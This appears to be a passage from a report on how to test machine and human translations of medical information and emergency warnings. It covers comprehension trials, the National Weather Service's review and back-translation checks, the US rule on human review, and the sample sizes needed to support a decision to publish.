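The floor effect is the most important explanation. Only 15% of those who read the professional translation passed, so the machine group had little room to do worse. Guessing may account for many of the passes. If the question about the main goal had four possible answers, a quarter of guessers would get it right, and half of those would also get the true-or-false question right. That makes 12.5%, barely below the actual results. On the true-or-false question alone, 53 of the 121 were right, fewer than the 60 or so that tossing coins would produce. (The researchers counted unanswered questions as wrong, which may explain the shortfall.)

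The sample was also small, with about 60 people in each group, so the trial is compatible with Google Translate being much worse or much better than the professional translation. If 15% of readers understand the professional translation, odds ratios of 0.33 and 2.99 correspond to about 6% and 35% understanding the Google Translate version. The professional group did 9 percentage points better on the true-or-false question, but with groups this small that could easily be chance.

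The main test's two questions couldn't cover 11 serious errors spread over a booklet, so the errors may have been in passages it didn't test. For example, the English says that the medicine will help "kill as many myeloma cells as possible", but the machine translation turned this into an instruction for the patient to kill them. This could alarm or baffle a patient, who could still learn from another page that the treatment isn't a cure.

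The source text is a weaker explanation, though it may have contributed. Myeloma UK wrote the booklet to a European standard for easy reading, and it states the aim of treatment explicitly. But the message that a medicine kills cancer cells without curing the cancer goes against what many people expect. Low health literacy, which the researchers did not measure, may also have mattered. All the participants could read Bengali, but those who mainly speak Sylheti may have found the written Bengali harder to follow. The trial did not test English speakers on the original, which would have helped to distinguish a difficult message from a poor translation.

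The assessors' marks are therefore much better evidence about the quality of the two translations, and the professional one clearly scored higher. But the comprehension test showed that the professional translation didn't work either. It met the standard for a translation diploma, yet 85% of its readers missed the main point. A hospital that relied only on bilingual raters would have published it with confidence.

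### A bilingual form and an interpreter

One to two weeks later, 92 of the participants returned for a simulated consultation, and 91 completed it. A haematologist explained the treatment through a professional interpreter, using the standard British consent form. Participants were randomly assigned to receive the form either in English only or in a bilingual version, with a professional Bengali translation next to the English.

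With the bilingual form, 27 of 45 people (60%) understood that the treatment would not cure the disease, compared with 16 of 46 (35%) with the English form. The adjusted odds ratio was 3.73, with an interval from 1.38 to 10.14, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. People with the bilingual form were also more confident that they understood. Their median total score was 4 out of 6, compared with 3 for people with the English form, but this difference was no longer significant after adjustment.

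The form may have helped the interpreters as much as the participants, because interpreters could read the Bengali aloud instead of translating specialist terms on the spot. Nobody tested a machine-translated form, so this result is not evidence for or against machine translation. It does show that the floor effect was not inevitable, since enough people understood the treatment after a doctor explained it aloud for the researchers to detect a difference between two documents. Still, 40% of those with the bilingual form misunderstood the aim of treatment minutes after the explanation.

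### Bushfires, sharks and algae in Melbourne

The most detailed study of how readers understand machine-translated emergency warnings is *Understanding and Improving Machine Translations for Emergency Communications* (Hajek, Pym and colleagues, 2024), a University of Melbourne report to the Victorian government. In December 2023, the researchers used Google Translate to translate three real warnings, about a bushfire, sharks and toxic algae in a lake, into Chinese, Greek, Spanish and Persian. The Persian was for speakers of Dari, the closely related Afghan variety, which Google Translate did not offer. In April 2024, eighteen people read the translations in their own language and answered ten multiple-choice questions, some about what a sentence meant and others about what they would do.

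The most dangerous error came from the English phrase "If you are caught in fire in your car". The fire in this phrase is around the car, but all four translations meant that the car itself was burning. The advice that followed, to close the windows and get down low, therefore made no sense. In the Chinese translation, "position the car towards the approaching fire" also became advice to park close to a fire.

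One question was about when to turn the car to face the fire. In a trial run with 44 Chinese-speaking translation students, nine answered correctly, 11 chose "when you have parked your car next to the fire", and most of the others were not sure. In a similar class in Spain, 12 of 29 students were right. They spent about eight times as long on this question as on any other, which suggests that response times are an easy way to find confusing sentences. Among the community readers, one of six Chinese speakers got it right, and all four Greek speakers were unsure.

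The remaining results are hard to interpret. The report gives percentages for groups of three to six people, so "33%" for Dari means one person. The Spanish group had five members, but most of its figures are also thirds, presumably because only three people answered those questions. A few of the questions were also faulty. One asked which of four things does not increase shark activity, and the answers included both a shouting swimmer and lifesavers on the beach. The warning mentions neither as a cause, so a reader who understood everything could still lose the mark. Another question, about what drivers heading for the warning area should do, was too easy because readers could rule out one of the wrong answers, "Find a church to pray in", without understanding the warning.

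The researchers also chose their ten problems from errors in the Chinese and Spanish translations. The Greek version told people in a car to cover the window with a woollen blanket, whereas the English told them to cover themselves. The test had no question about the blanket, so Greek readers could do well on it and still make this mistake. An agency would do better to write its questions from the instructions in the source text, before anyone has looked for errors in the translation. It can then use the same questions for every language and can catch errors that no reviewer has noticed.

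The follow-up interviews were at least as informative as the scores. The Greek readers said they had answered many questions by guesswork and common sense. A Spanish translator said, "It's all wrong, but we understand it perfectly". Readers also saw two improved versions, one corrected by a translator and one that Google Translate made from clearer English. The clearer English replaced the troublesome phrase with "If you are in your car and you cannot escape the fire". All six Chinese readers then understood the passage, though they were also reading about the same fire for the second or third time. One Dari reader was still unsure after all three versions.

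### Newer tests of emergency text

The newest published reader test of translated emergency advice appears to be the earthquake study by Ayvazyan and colleagues, which used translations GPT-4o made in October 2024. Besides the doorway and driving questions, they asked Spanish speakers what they should do when they read *sujétate* ("hold on"), and 79% correctly chose holding on to a fixed object. Only 46% of the Chinese speakers understood that "a simple list of what to do" was a guide to earthquake safety. Others took it for a workplace to-do list or a list of pending matters.

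One of their questions shows how awkward wording can spoil a result. Readers saw four pictures of body positions and were asked to choose every one that did *not* match the instruction to drop to the ground. People easily overlook a "not" in a question, just as they do in a warning. The paper's discussion counts 69 of the Chinese speakers' selections as choices of a dangerous position, but its table lists 69 as correct. These figures can't establish how many readers the Chinese wording would mislead, though it may well be risky.

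The researchers then had ChatGPT list the features of good warnings in each language and revise its translations accordingly. In Spanish, the misleading "door" became a "door frame", and in Chinese the list became a checklist of safety steps. They conclude that such prompts can make translations considerably easier to understand and act on. This is plausible, but they did not ask new readers the same questions about the revised versions, so the conclusion rests on their own judgment of the changes.

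Castaldo and colleagues, who simplified Italian crisis messages in 2026, recommend that future studies ask foreign residents to interpret such messages and say what they would do. Current models probably avoid many of the errors that confused readers in Melbourne, but nobody seems to have published a test of this kind for a model released in 2026.

### Ratings of clarity, trust and urgency

It is easier to ask readers how clear a text is than to test whether they understood it. Rossetti, O'Brien and Cadwell (2020), in *Comprehension and Trust in Crises*, asked 61 native speakers of Italian how clear they found Irish advice on preparing for floods. Each person read one message in English and two in Italian, and could choose to read a second set of three. The researchers told participants that Google Translate had produced both Italian messages and that only one had been corrected. One of the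 researchers had actually corrected both, partly because circulating unedited safety advice seemed too risky.

| Average clarity rating out of 4 | English | Italian, labelled uncorrected | Italian, labelled corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 Italians in English-speaking countries | 3.66 | 3.64 | 3.74 |
| 13 Italians in Italy | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.29 |

None of the differences between versions was statistically significant. The Italians abroad had almost no room to rate the translations higher than the English, another ceiling effect. Those in Italy, whose English was weaker, seemed to benefit from Italian, but 13 people are too few to be sure. The three versions also contained different advice, and each piece of advice always appeared under the same label, so a preference for one version could reflect its content.

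Every translation in the study had been edited by a human, so the results don't show how well people understand unedited machine translation. Participants also didn't have to show that they had understood the advice. The most useful finding is that readers who rated a message as clearer also tended to trust it more, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.69. Their comments show how much the label can matter, too. One participant wrote that a message was clear but that "it's obvious that it's a raw translation", although it had been edited.

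Ratings can also measure whether a translation keeps the urgency of the original. Ticona and Anastasopoulos studied this with 100 disaster scenarios, translated by the 2022 model NLLB-200. Two native speakers of each of the four languages rated the scenarios, all using the same six levels of urgency. One rated the first half in English and the second half in translation, and the other did the reverse.

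As a result, the English and translated ratings of a scenario always came from different people. When one rating was "Critical" and the other "Not Urgent", the translation may have lost the urgency, or the two people may have disagreed. Small shifts were common. Two-thirds of the scenarios rated "Very Low" in English were rated "Low" in translation, perhaps only because one person was slightly stricter than another. Four people rated each scenario in English, so the study has the data for a fairer comparison. If those four disagreed with each other about as often as the English and translated ratings differed, there would be little reason to blame the translation. The paper reports that the overall spread of ratings was similar across languages, but this doesn't show whether people agreed on individual scenarios.

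A better design would give each version of a warning to several people and ask when they would act. A reader who says they would boil the water "tonight, before anyone drinks" shows that they have understood the urgency, which a rating of "High" doesn't guarantee.

### Recruiting the readers

Hibbs and colleagues enrolled 123 people in just over two weeks, which suggests that finding suitable readers need not take long for a large community. Community leaders told people about the study, and the team used social media and visited existing groups. Participants received a £20 voucher for each part of the study. Before agreeing to take part, they could watch an explanation in Bengali as well as read one. This approach has two drawbacks. The researchers don't know how many people heard about the study and declined, and people who belong to community groups may have more help with official letters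 than those who don't.

The most common problem in these tests is that volunteers know too much English. Rossetti and colleagues advertised through universities, embassies and cultural organisations, and most of the Italians abroad who responded gave their English the top rating. They then extended the study to Italy to find people who knew less English. Most of the Melbourne readers were also fluent in English, and the earthquake study relied on students of translation and interpreting.

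Readers who know English can often work out what a bad translation was supposed to say. Google Translate rendered "make a U-turn" word for word into Spanish and Dari, which is not the usual phrasing in either language, but every Spanish and Dari reader still chose the right action. They may have recognised the English idiom, which a resident without English could not do, or they may have just ruled out the answer involving a church.

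Hibbs and colleagues admitted only people who preferred to receive medical information in Bengali or Sylheti, but just 76% of them rated their English as fair or worse. A more direct check of volunteers' English is to give them a short English notice at the end of the session and ask one question about it. The agency can then report the results separately for those who couldn't answer, since they are the ones who depend on the translation.

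Written tests also exclude people who can't read. People speak Sylheti far more than they write it, and it no longer has a standard script of its own, although many speakers can read Bengali. The London trial required participants to read Bengali, so its low scores came from the more literate part of the community. One of the Dari readers in Melbourne said that some community members couldn't read their first language and asked for audio messages instead. Hajek and colleagues concluded that for this group, unedited machine translations could not be considered better than no translation at all. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three readers, but the case for spoken messages doesn't depend on it.

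For languages that people speak more than they write, an agency should test a recording. It can play the message once or twice, as people would hear it, and then ask the questions aloud. Community partners can help write the script and find listeners. *PPI in LifeMap-QUEST*, which describes making videos in several languages with such partners for a clinical study, reports that professional translation alone may not be enough, because listeners interpret a message through their own knowledge and values. A community partner can point out an unfamiliar word before the test, but may understand the message too well to stand in for the people who will hear it.

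## Checks used by services that already publish machine translations

The US National Weather Service publishes AI translations of forecasts and warnings during storms. A comprehension test takes weeks to organise, but a tornado warning may be out of date within the hour. The agency therefore relies on checks it can make in advance, automatically or after publication.

### Two routes to the public

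Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues describe the first route from a pilot in San Juan. Software from the vendor LILT drafts a translation, and a bilingual forecaster edits it. Whenever the forecaster changes a word, the system rechecks the rest of the sentence. A second person then refines the text and marks each sentence as reviewed. The system stores these sentences and inserts the approved translation if exactly the same English sentence appears again. In the pilot, forecasters had an hour for final changes before the system released the text.

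On the second route, an urgent warning goes to a tool called Instant Translate, and the translation reaches the public without anyone reviewing it first. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reports that translation takes about one minute. Instant Translate also uses the stored sentences where it can and generates the rest.

An unreviewed warning may therefore consist largely of sentences that a forecaster once approved. Standing advice, such as an instruction to shelter in a basement, is the most likely to recur word for word. Places, times and wind speeds change with every storm, so the newly generated sentences tend to be the ones that tell people whether they are in danger and when. LILT prepared the system for this by training it on about 200 artificial sentences with interchangeable days, temperatures and wind speeds. Reusing stored sentences is also risky, because a mistake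 that a reviewer missed will reappear in every warning that uses the sentence.

The National Weather Service's *Soliciting Comments on Experimental Spanish-Translated Tropical Cyclone Products* (2026) warns that not every translation is reviewed before it goes out. It covers several kinds of hurricane bulletin for the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. The agency's *Soliciting comments on expansion of experimental Spanish-Translated Tropical Cyclone Products* (2026) gives the same warning for the central Pacific and for storms that have moved inland. Each bulletin has a disclaimer in Spanish that it may contain errors and omissions and that the English text is the authorised version. These warnings are honest, but they give little help to people who can't read the English.

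### A score that needs an editor

LILT's word prediction accuracy score for the San Juan translations compares the system's suggestions with the human editor's final wording. It was 95% in 2022 and 99% in 2023. Even at 99%, the editor changed some words, and the score doesn't show whether those changes were stylistic or corrected errors such as a missing "not".

LILT does not calculate a score for Instant Translate, because no editor reviews the output and there are no edits to compare with the suggestions. The agency can't assume that the 99% figure applies there too, since it comes from one office's work on two kinds of Spanish bulletin. A Vietnamese tornado warning, for example, differs in both language and subject vocabulary.

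Publicity about the programme blurs this distinction. In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings*, Trujillo-Falcón says the AI completes some translations in 5 to 7 minutes with accuracy scores above 95%. Both figures match those for the edited route, where the 5 to 7 minutes are a forecaster's working time. Readers could easily mistake the 95% figure for the accuracy of unchecked warnings.

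### The back-translation dashboard

The Weather Service built a dashboard to score the unreviewed translations. It collects each translation from LILT, pairs every sentence with the English original and has a separate model translate the sentence back into English. Five programs then compare the back-translation with the original. The agency wanted scores for single sentences as well as a "report card" that would show, for example, whether tornado warnings were being translated less well than hurricane warnings.

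The agency back-translates with a model that has not been trained on weather bulletins. This is sensible because the trained back-translator in Oksanen's study often hid errors. The agency accepts that the English will sound rough and treats the comparison as a worst case.

Staff who don't read Vietnamese can look up a low-scoring sentence, read its back-translation and decide whether to investigate. They rely mainly on BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and COMET, a trained program that compares meaning. The other three programs often gave artificially low scores to sentences with names and numbers, which are common in the agency's warnings.

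The dashboard is still a prototype. A low score can lead to an investigation and more training for the system, but it does not seem to stop a warning from going out, since the workflow that Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues describe has no step for this. A flash flood may be over before anyone investigates a poor translation of the warning.

### "Tropical Weather Outlook"

The agency's example, "Tropical Weather Outlook", shows how hard the scores are to interpret. The phrase is the title of a regular bulletin on where tropical storms may form. The table shows the results for Spanish and French, with the agency's benchmarks for good and bad scores.

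| | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | Perspectiva sobre las Condiciones del Tiempo en el Trópico | Aperçu des conditions météorologiques tropicales |
| Machine translation | Identical to the human one | Prévisions météorologiques tropicales |
| Back-translation | Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics | Tropical weather forecast |
| BLEU (good above 50, bad below 15) | 6.6 | 0 |
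| COMET (good above 0.7, bad below 0.3) | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Edit rate (good below 30, bad above 70) | 200 | 33 |

The Spanish machine translation is identical to the human translation, yet it has a lower COMET score and a much higher edit rate than the French. The edit rate is the number of changes needed to turn the back-translation into the original, as a percentage of the number of words in the original. The Spanish back-translation needs four deletions and two replacements to match the three-word title, so its edit rate is 6/3, or 200%. The French needs one replacement, "outlook" for "forecast", so its edit rate is 33%.

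The French translation uses *prévisions* ("forecast") instead of the human translator's preferred *aperçu* ("overview"). COMET still scores it 0.94, presumably because "tropical weather forecast" and "Tropical Weather Outlook" mean nearly the same in English. The difference may not matter much to a French speaker either, although the title no longer distinguishes this bulletin from an ordinary forecast.

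The BLEU scores are almost meaningless for a phrase this short, because BLEU counts matching sequences of up to four words and a three-word phrase contains no four-word sequence. With the settings that reproduce the Spanish score of 6.6, even a perfect back-translation, "Tropical Weather Outlook", would score 0.

Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues deliberately chose a very short phrase to illustrate how the metrics respond to back-translation, and they caution that it doesn't measure the system's overall performance. BLEU should work better on a complete warning. Even then, a good translation that comes back in unexpected words can score lower than a weaker one that comes back in familiar words, because the metrics compare English with English.

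By the agency's benchmarks, both titles have good COMET scores and bad BLEU scores, and these are the two metrics it relies on most. A person therefore has to decide whether each translation is good, and for the French title that person would need to know French. The paper includes no dashboard scores for whole warnings and no count of how many low scores reflected real errors, so outsiders can't tell how well the dashboard works.

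### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Visitors to the National Weather Service's website can also rate each translated text with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The site records each vote with the product's file name, message type, language and time, and a thumbs-down sends the translation to a human reviewer. According to the agency's *Experimental NWS Translation Website* (2025), visitors can also write comments in surveys in English and the five target languages.

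Reader reports can work well for errors that are obvious from the translation alone, such as a garbled sentence, a word that nobody in the readers' community uses or a paragraph left in English. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, Facebook automatically translated a correct Spanish post by the National Hurricane Center into English and turned the term for "storm surge" into "cyclonic dizziness". Alarmed and amused comments followed at once. The agency's own checks could not have caught Facebook's error, but anyone who read English could see that something was wrong.

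A fluent translation that gives the wrong evacuation time would attract no such comments. The website displays the English beside the translation, but only bilingual visitors, who need the translation least, can compare the two. Someone who reads only Samoan can't. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with omissions, which readers may not notice when the remaining text reads smoothly.

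Most people who rely on a warning will probably never vote. Some hear it from a relative or see it on social media, and others are busy moving their children to safety. MeriTalk reports that the translations are hard to find because they are behind several menus on a website separate from the agency's main site. If 1,000 people opened a faulty warning, 20 compared it closely with the English and one of those 20 voted, the agency would get one thumbs-down. It might also get several thumbs-up from people who liked how clearly the warning was written.

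A vote can also reflect something other than the translation, such as a forecast that turned out wrong. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues write that the vote totals quantify accuracy as the public perceives it, but they have not yet analysed the totals. The votes are best used to choose which translations to inspect, and a lack of votes is not evidence that a translation is safe.

### The programme in 2026

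The National Weather Service's AI translation programme is established but still partly experimental. GAO's *Weather Safety* (2026), a January audit for Congress, lists five languages: Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. About a quarter of forecast offices were taking part, along with the National Hurricane Center. A later poster by the programme's team, *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2026), lists 31 offices and "up to 12 languages". The poster may include languages added after April 2026, when the agency's contract first allowed work on new ones, or it may count languages differently.

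The Spanish versions of the Tropical Weather Outlook and the public advisory are operational for the Atlantic but still experimental for the eastern Pacific. Spanish forecast discussions and updates are experimental for both regions. The agency is collecting comments on the experimental products until 30 November 2027.

The National Weather Service does not use AI for its Spanish emergency alerts to mobile phones, because wireless carriers can't transmit some of the characters, according to Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026). It uses templates that avoid those characters. From 2028, carriers will have to support template alerts in English and 14 other languages. Translators can check a template long before a storm, but the details someone adds on the day can still be wrong.

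The programme's contract expired in March 2025, and translations stopped for several weeks. The new contract cut annual funding from about $1 million to $600,000 and left the agency with limited ability to improve its translation models. This makes the dashboard less useful, because the agency may be unable to provide more training for the bulletins that need it. GAO found that the agency had set no measurable performance goals for the project, so it is unclear how poor the translations into a language would have to be before the agency stopped publishing them.

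Research with readers has begun, mostly in Spanish. Gaviria Pabon's doctoral dissertation, *MAS ALLÁ DE LAS PALABRAS*, used a survey experiment to study how Spanish speakers judge AI translations of tropical weather alerts and how these judgements affect their understanding, belief and response. However, judging a translation's quality is a different task from answering questions about its content. The Council of Graduate Schools' *How Joseph Trujillo-Falcón Is Reshaping Weather Communication for Multilingual Communities* describes plans for a national survey that would test AI-generated messages in Spanish, Mandarin and Vietnamese. Nobody appears to have published a comprehension test of the agency's Chinese, Vietnamese, French or Samoan warnings.

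Interviews can reveal problems that a dashboard or a vote would miss. For the Natural Hazards Center's *La Voz de la Experiencia*, Gaviria Pabón interviewed 25 Spanish speakers in the Tampa Bay area a year after Hurricane Milton. They said alerts in Spanish had helped them understand the situation and feel more confident about how to prepare. Yet some who understood the warnings stayed at home because they were unsure about shelters or worried about transport and costs. The interviews show that people may not act on a warning even when it is accurate and they understand it, but they covered alerts from many sources, so they can't show how well the Weather Service's AI translations worked.

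### The US rule on human review

Hospitals in the United States have less freedom than the Weather Service. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes, including those that receive money from the federal health department, HHS. The regulation that implements it, in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, allows machine translation but requires human review if any one of three conditions applies:

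- the text is "critical to the rights, benefits, or meaningful access" of a person with limited English
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

In these cases, "the translation must be reviewed by a qualified human translator". Discharge instructions with drug doses would meet at least two of the conditions. A boil-water notice from a health department covered by the rule would almost certainly meet the second.

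The regulation defines a qualified translator by ability and doesn't require a particular degree or certificate. The translator must have demonstrated proficiency in writing and understanding both languages, and must follow professional ethics, including confidentiality. They must translate accurately and impartially, use the necessary specialist vocabulary, add or omit nothing, and preserve the tone and emotional level of the original. The tone requirement is useful for warnings because a translation that loses the urgency of the original would fail it.

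McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility* explains that HHS does not accept an employee's own claim to be proficient, so a nurse who grew up speaking Spanish doesn't qualify automatically. It also reports that critical machine translations need review "as soon as practicable". The regulation sets no deadline, and that wording seems to leave room for an urgent message to go out before a translator checks it.

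The review requirement for hospitals was still in force on 20 July 2026. A federal court struck down parts of the same rules in October 2025, but the decision concerned provisions on gender identity, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*. Two changes in federal policy that favored English in 2025 also left the requirement in place. In March an executive order made English the official language of the United States, and in July the Justice Department told agencies to reduce "non-essential" multilingual services and use AI to make translation cheaper.

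HHS proposed the requirement in 2022. According to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, HHS's review of the research had found error rates too high for practical use. Those studies predate today's language models, so the original justification is weaker now, at least for Spanish. The case for review remains strong for languages in which raters still find many harmful errors, and the rule does not distinguish between languages.

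The rule also leaves the quality of the review to the hospital. It doesn't set a maximum number of errors, or require a second reviewer or testing with patients. The professional translation of the myeloma booklet in London would probably have passed such a review, although most of its readers missed the main point.

### Canada and Switzerland

Météo, Canada's old system for translating weather reports, had a built-in check because it left some material to human translators. This is safer than machine-translating every sentence, provided the system can detect what it can't translate. A rule-based system with a small vocabulary can do this fairly easily, because an unknown word or construction stops it. A modern language model will produce a fluent sentence from almost anything, so an agency that wants the same protection has to add a separate check.

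Switzerland's English alert feed uses tags that appear to mark machine translation. Readers can tell from a tag that they should be careful, but not where the mistake is. The misleading drought notice for the Basel area had such a tag. A simple check that every paragraph had been translated would have caught the partly German fire ban from Zurich.

### Errors that nobody reports

Translating the Tropical Weather Outlook in San Juan used to take 10 to 30 minutes, and the longer public advisory took up to an hour. By 2023, the outlook took 2 to 3 minutes and the advisory took 5 to 7. Much of this saving came from reusing approved sentences, so an office that starts without a store of them can expect to save less time at first.

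PBS News' *National Weather Service pauses severe weather alerts in Spanish and other languages* reports that when the service was interrupted in 2025, broadcasters who had used the translations had to provide their own. An emergency-management official in Washington State said that a multi-state working group had also relied on the alerts. This reliance shows that the translations are useful, but people can rely on a translation without noticing its errors.

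The number of reported errors is much harder to interpret. Ten reports in a hurricane season could mean 20 errors if readers report half of them, or 2,000 if they report one in 200. Reports can also fall without the translations becoming more accurate. If a new model writes more fluently but makes just as many factual mistakes, readers will notice fewer of them and report fewer.

After a model is in use, the Weather Service has professional translators and bilingual meteorologists review translations each month. They work from a selection of texts covering different seasons, regions and types of hazard, which the team calls the "balanced diet". The review is meant to keep the models up to date. Because the texts are chosen for variety, it can't provide an error rate for the warnings people received. But the dashboard's database already stores the English and translated sentences side by side,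 so independent bilingual raters could check a random sample and estimate how many errors nobody reported.

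## How much testing supports a decision to publish

If independent raters checked a random sample of the Weather Service's warnings and found no critical errors, the agency could conclude that such errors are uncommon, but not that they never happen. The strength of that conclusion depends mainly on the sample size.

### What a clean sample rules out

If a system makes a critical error in a share $p$ of all sections, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen sections contain none is $(1-p)^n$. The usual approach is to find the value of $p$ at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

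$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Drug-safety researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that nobody has seen yet. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, had a planned sample of 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

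The Seattle study rated 148 sections in each language. Even if the raters had found no critical errors, the true rate could have been as high as about 2%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher takes about 3,000 sections with no critical errors, or nearly 700 discharge instructions like Seattle's. A single critical error in the sample raises the upper limit on the true rate by more than half.

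| Sections checked | Highest plausible rate with no errors found | With one error found |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 148 | 2% | 3.2% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

An agency has to apply the rule to each language separately, just as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies it to patients of different ages and sexes. If 148 clean sections are split evenly between four languages, the limit for each language is about 8%. The article also notes that regulators advise against using spontaneous reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Thumbs-down votes on a translation website have the same weakness as a measure of how common translation errors are.

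How much a clean result shows also depends on how carefully people looked for problems, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out about drug trials. Suppose a rater notices only 65% of critical errors, roughly the rate at which one professional linguist found another's major errors. Then 148 clean sections put the upper limit on the rate of critical errors at 3.1% instead of 2%.

The rule also assumes that the sample resembles what the agency publishes. Martos and colleagues skipped duplicate diagnoses to get a wide range of texts, which was sensible for comparing translations. But skipping duplicates gives a template that a hospital hands out every day the same weight as one it uses twice a year, so the error rate per section isn't the rate that families experience.

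### From sentences to whole messages

Residents receive whole messages, and a longer message is more likely to contain an error. In the 2019 test of Google Translate, about 2% of Spanish sentences had a potentially harmful error. At that rate, if errors occur independently, about one in ten five-sentence messages (1 − 0.98⁵) and one in three 20-sentence leaflets would contain at least one such error. To keep the figure for five-sentence messages down to 1%, the rate per sentence must be at most about 0.2%. Showing that takes about 1,500 test sentences with no potentially harmful errors.

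Errors tend to cluster in particular messages. A system that lacks the local word for tap water may mistranslate it in every sentence of a boil-water notice and make no mistakes in a heat warning. In the extreme case, 2% of five-sentence messages have an error in every sentence and the rest have none. The rate per sentence is still 2%, but only 2% of messages are dangerous, compared with 10% if each error fell in a different message.

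In Seattle's Spanish translations, the machine and the professional translators each produced ten faulty sections across 34 instructions. The machine's affected eight instructions and the professionals' only four. Ten faulty sections scattered at random over 34 instructions of equal length would affect about nine, so the machine's were spread almost at random, while the professionals' were clustered. This may be because a human translator who misunderstands a term repeats the mistake throughout the text, but the numbers are too small to be sure that the patterns really differed.

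Clustering also makes a sample less informative, because five sections of the same leaflet tell raters less than five sections from different leaflets. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the average number of sections per message, and $\rho$ measures how alike sections of the same message are, from 0 (no more alike than sections of different messages) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). Seattle's instructions averaged about 4.4 sections each. With a modest $\rho$ of 0.2, its 148 sections would count as about 89 independent ones, and a clean result would leave a limit of 3.4%. With a $\rho$ of 1, they would count as only 34, and the limit would be about 9%.

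An agency that can pay for 300 section ratings learns more about the error rate per section by testing one section from each of 300 messages than by testing all five sections of 60 leaflets. To estimate how many of its messages are dangerous, however, it needs raters to read complete messages, and it must test 300 and find none dangerous to rule out a rate of 1 in 100.

### How many readers a comprehension test needs

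Comparing two translations takes far more readers than most studies have had. The usual formula for the number of readers in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of readers who understand each version. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If 80% understand one version and 70% the other, $n$ is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 readers per group.

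The London trial of the myeloma booklet had about 60 people per group. Hibbs and colleagues had no earlier data from which to calculate a sample size, so they recruited as many people as time and money allowed. A trial with groups of 60 has about a one in four chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 70%. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference, it would need a gap of about 23 points, such as 80% against 57%. The study of the bilingual consent form found a significant difference with even smaller groups because the gap was 25 points.

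Showing that a machine translation is not much worse takes at least as many readers as showing that it is. If the true comprehension rate is 80% for each version, ruling out a deficit of 10 percentage points takes about 250 readers per group, and ruling out a deficit of 5 points takes about 1,000.

Few towns could find 500 Tigrinya readers. Fortunately, a decision about one notice doesn't require such a comparison. The town mainly needs to find out whether anything in the notice misleads people, and this takes fewer readers. Perneger, Courvoisier and colleagues (2014), in *Sample size for pre-tests of questionnaires*, calculated how often small groups would reveal a problem:

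| Readers | Chance of seeing a problem that affects 5% of people | 10% of people | 20% of people | Highest plausible share affected if nobody has the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 89% | 26% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% | 99% | 14% |
| 30 | 79% | 96% | over 99% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | over 99% | over 99% | 6% |

They recommend testing with 30 readers by default, and with about 30 more after any correction. That is a reasonable starting point for a warning too, but even if all 30 answer correctly, one household in ten could still misunderstand the warning and drink unsafe water.

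These figures assume that the test reveals every misunderstanding. Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, include the chance $d$ that the test reveals a problem when it occurs, so the chance of finding it among $n$ readers is $1-(1-dp)^n$. They note that people who can't understand a question tend to get stuck, which is easy to notice, whereas people who misunderstand it just answer. Someone reading a notice that has lost its "not" would likewise answer without getting stuck. If 10% of readers misunderstand an instruction and the test reveals only half of these cases, it needs 32 readers instead of 16 for an 80% chance of finding the problem. Asking readers what they would do, rather than whether the notice is clear, should raise $d$ at no extra cost.

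Blair and Conrad also simulated samples of different sizes from real interviews and found that larger samples consistently revealed serious problems that small ones missed. A test with ten readers can still be enough to reject a text, although ten correct answers would not be enough to approve one. When 85% of readers miss the main point, as with the professional translation of the myeloma booklet, there is a more than 99% chance that at least five of ten test readers will miss it.

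### Procedures for translating patient questionnaires

Health researchers have a standard procedure for translating questionnaires in which patients report their own symptoms and quality of life. Wild, Grove and colleagues (2005), in *Principles of Good Practice for the Translation and Cultural Adaptation Process*, wrote it for ISPOR, an international society for health economics and outcomes research. It has ten steps:

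1. Prepare an explanation of what each question is meant to measure.
2. Have at least two translators work independently.
3. Reconcile their versions into one.
4. Have someone who has not seen the original translate this version back.
5. Compare the back-translation with the original and correct the translation.
6. Harmonise the translation with those in other languages.
7. Try it out on five to eight people from the target population, in interviews known as cognitive debriefing.
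8. Revise it in light of what they misunderstood.
9. Proofread it.
10. Write a report that records every decision.

Wild and colleagues also list the risk of omitting each step, which helps an agency that can't afford all ten. But they concede that no published research had shown any one approach to be superior, and they call the need for a separate harmonisation step "unproven". *The Translation and Cultural Adaptation of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* (2005), a harsher commentary published alongside the guidance, described the principles as a synthesis of opinions with no scientific evidence behind them and no meaningful test of the finished translation.

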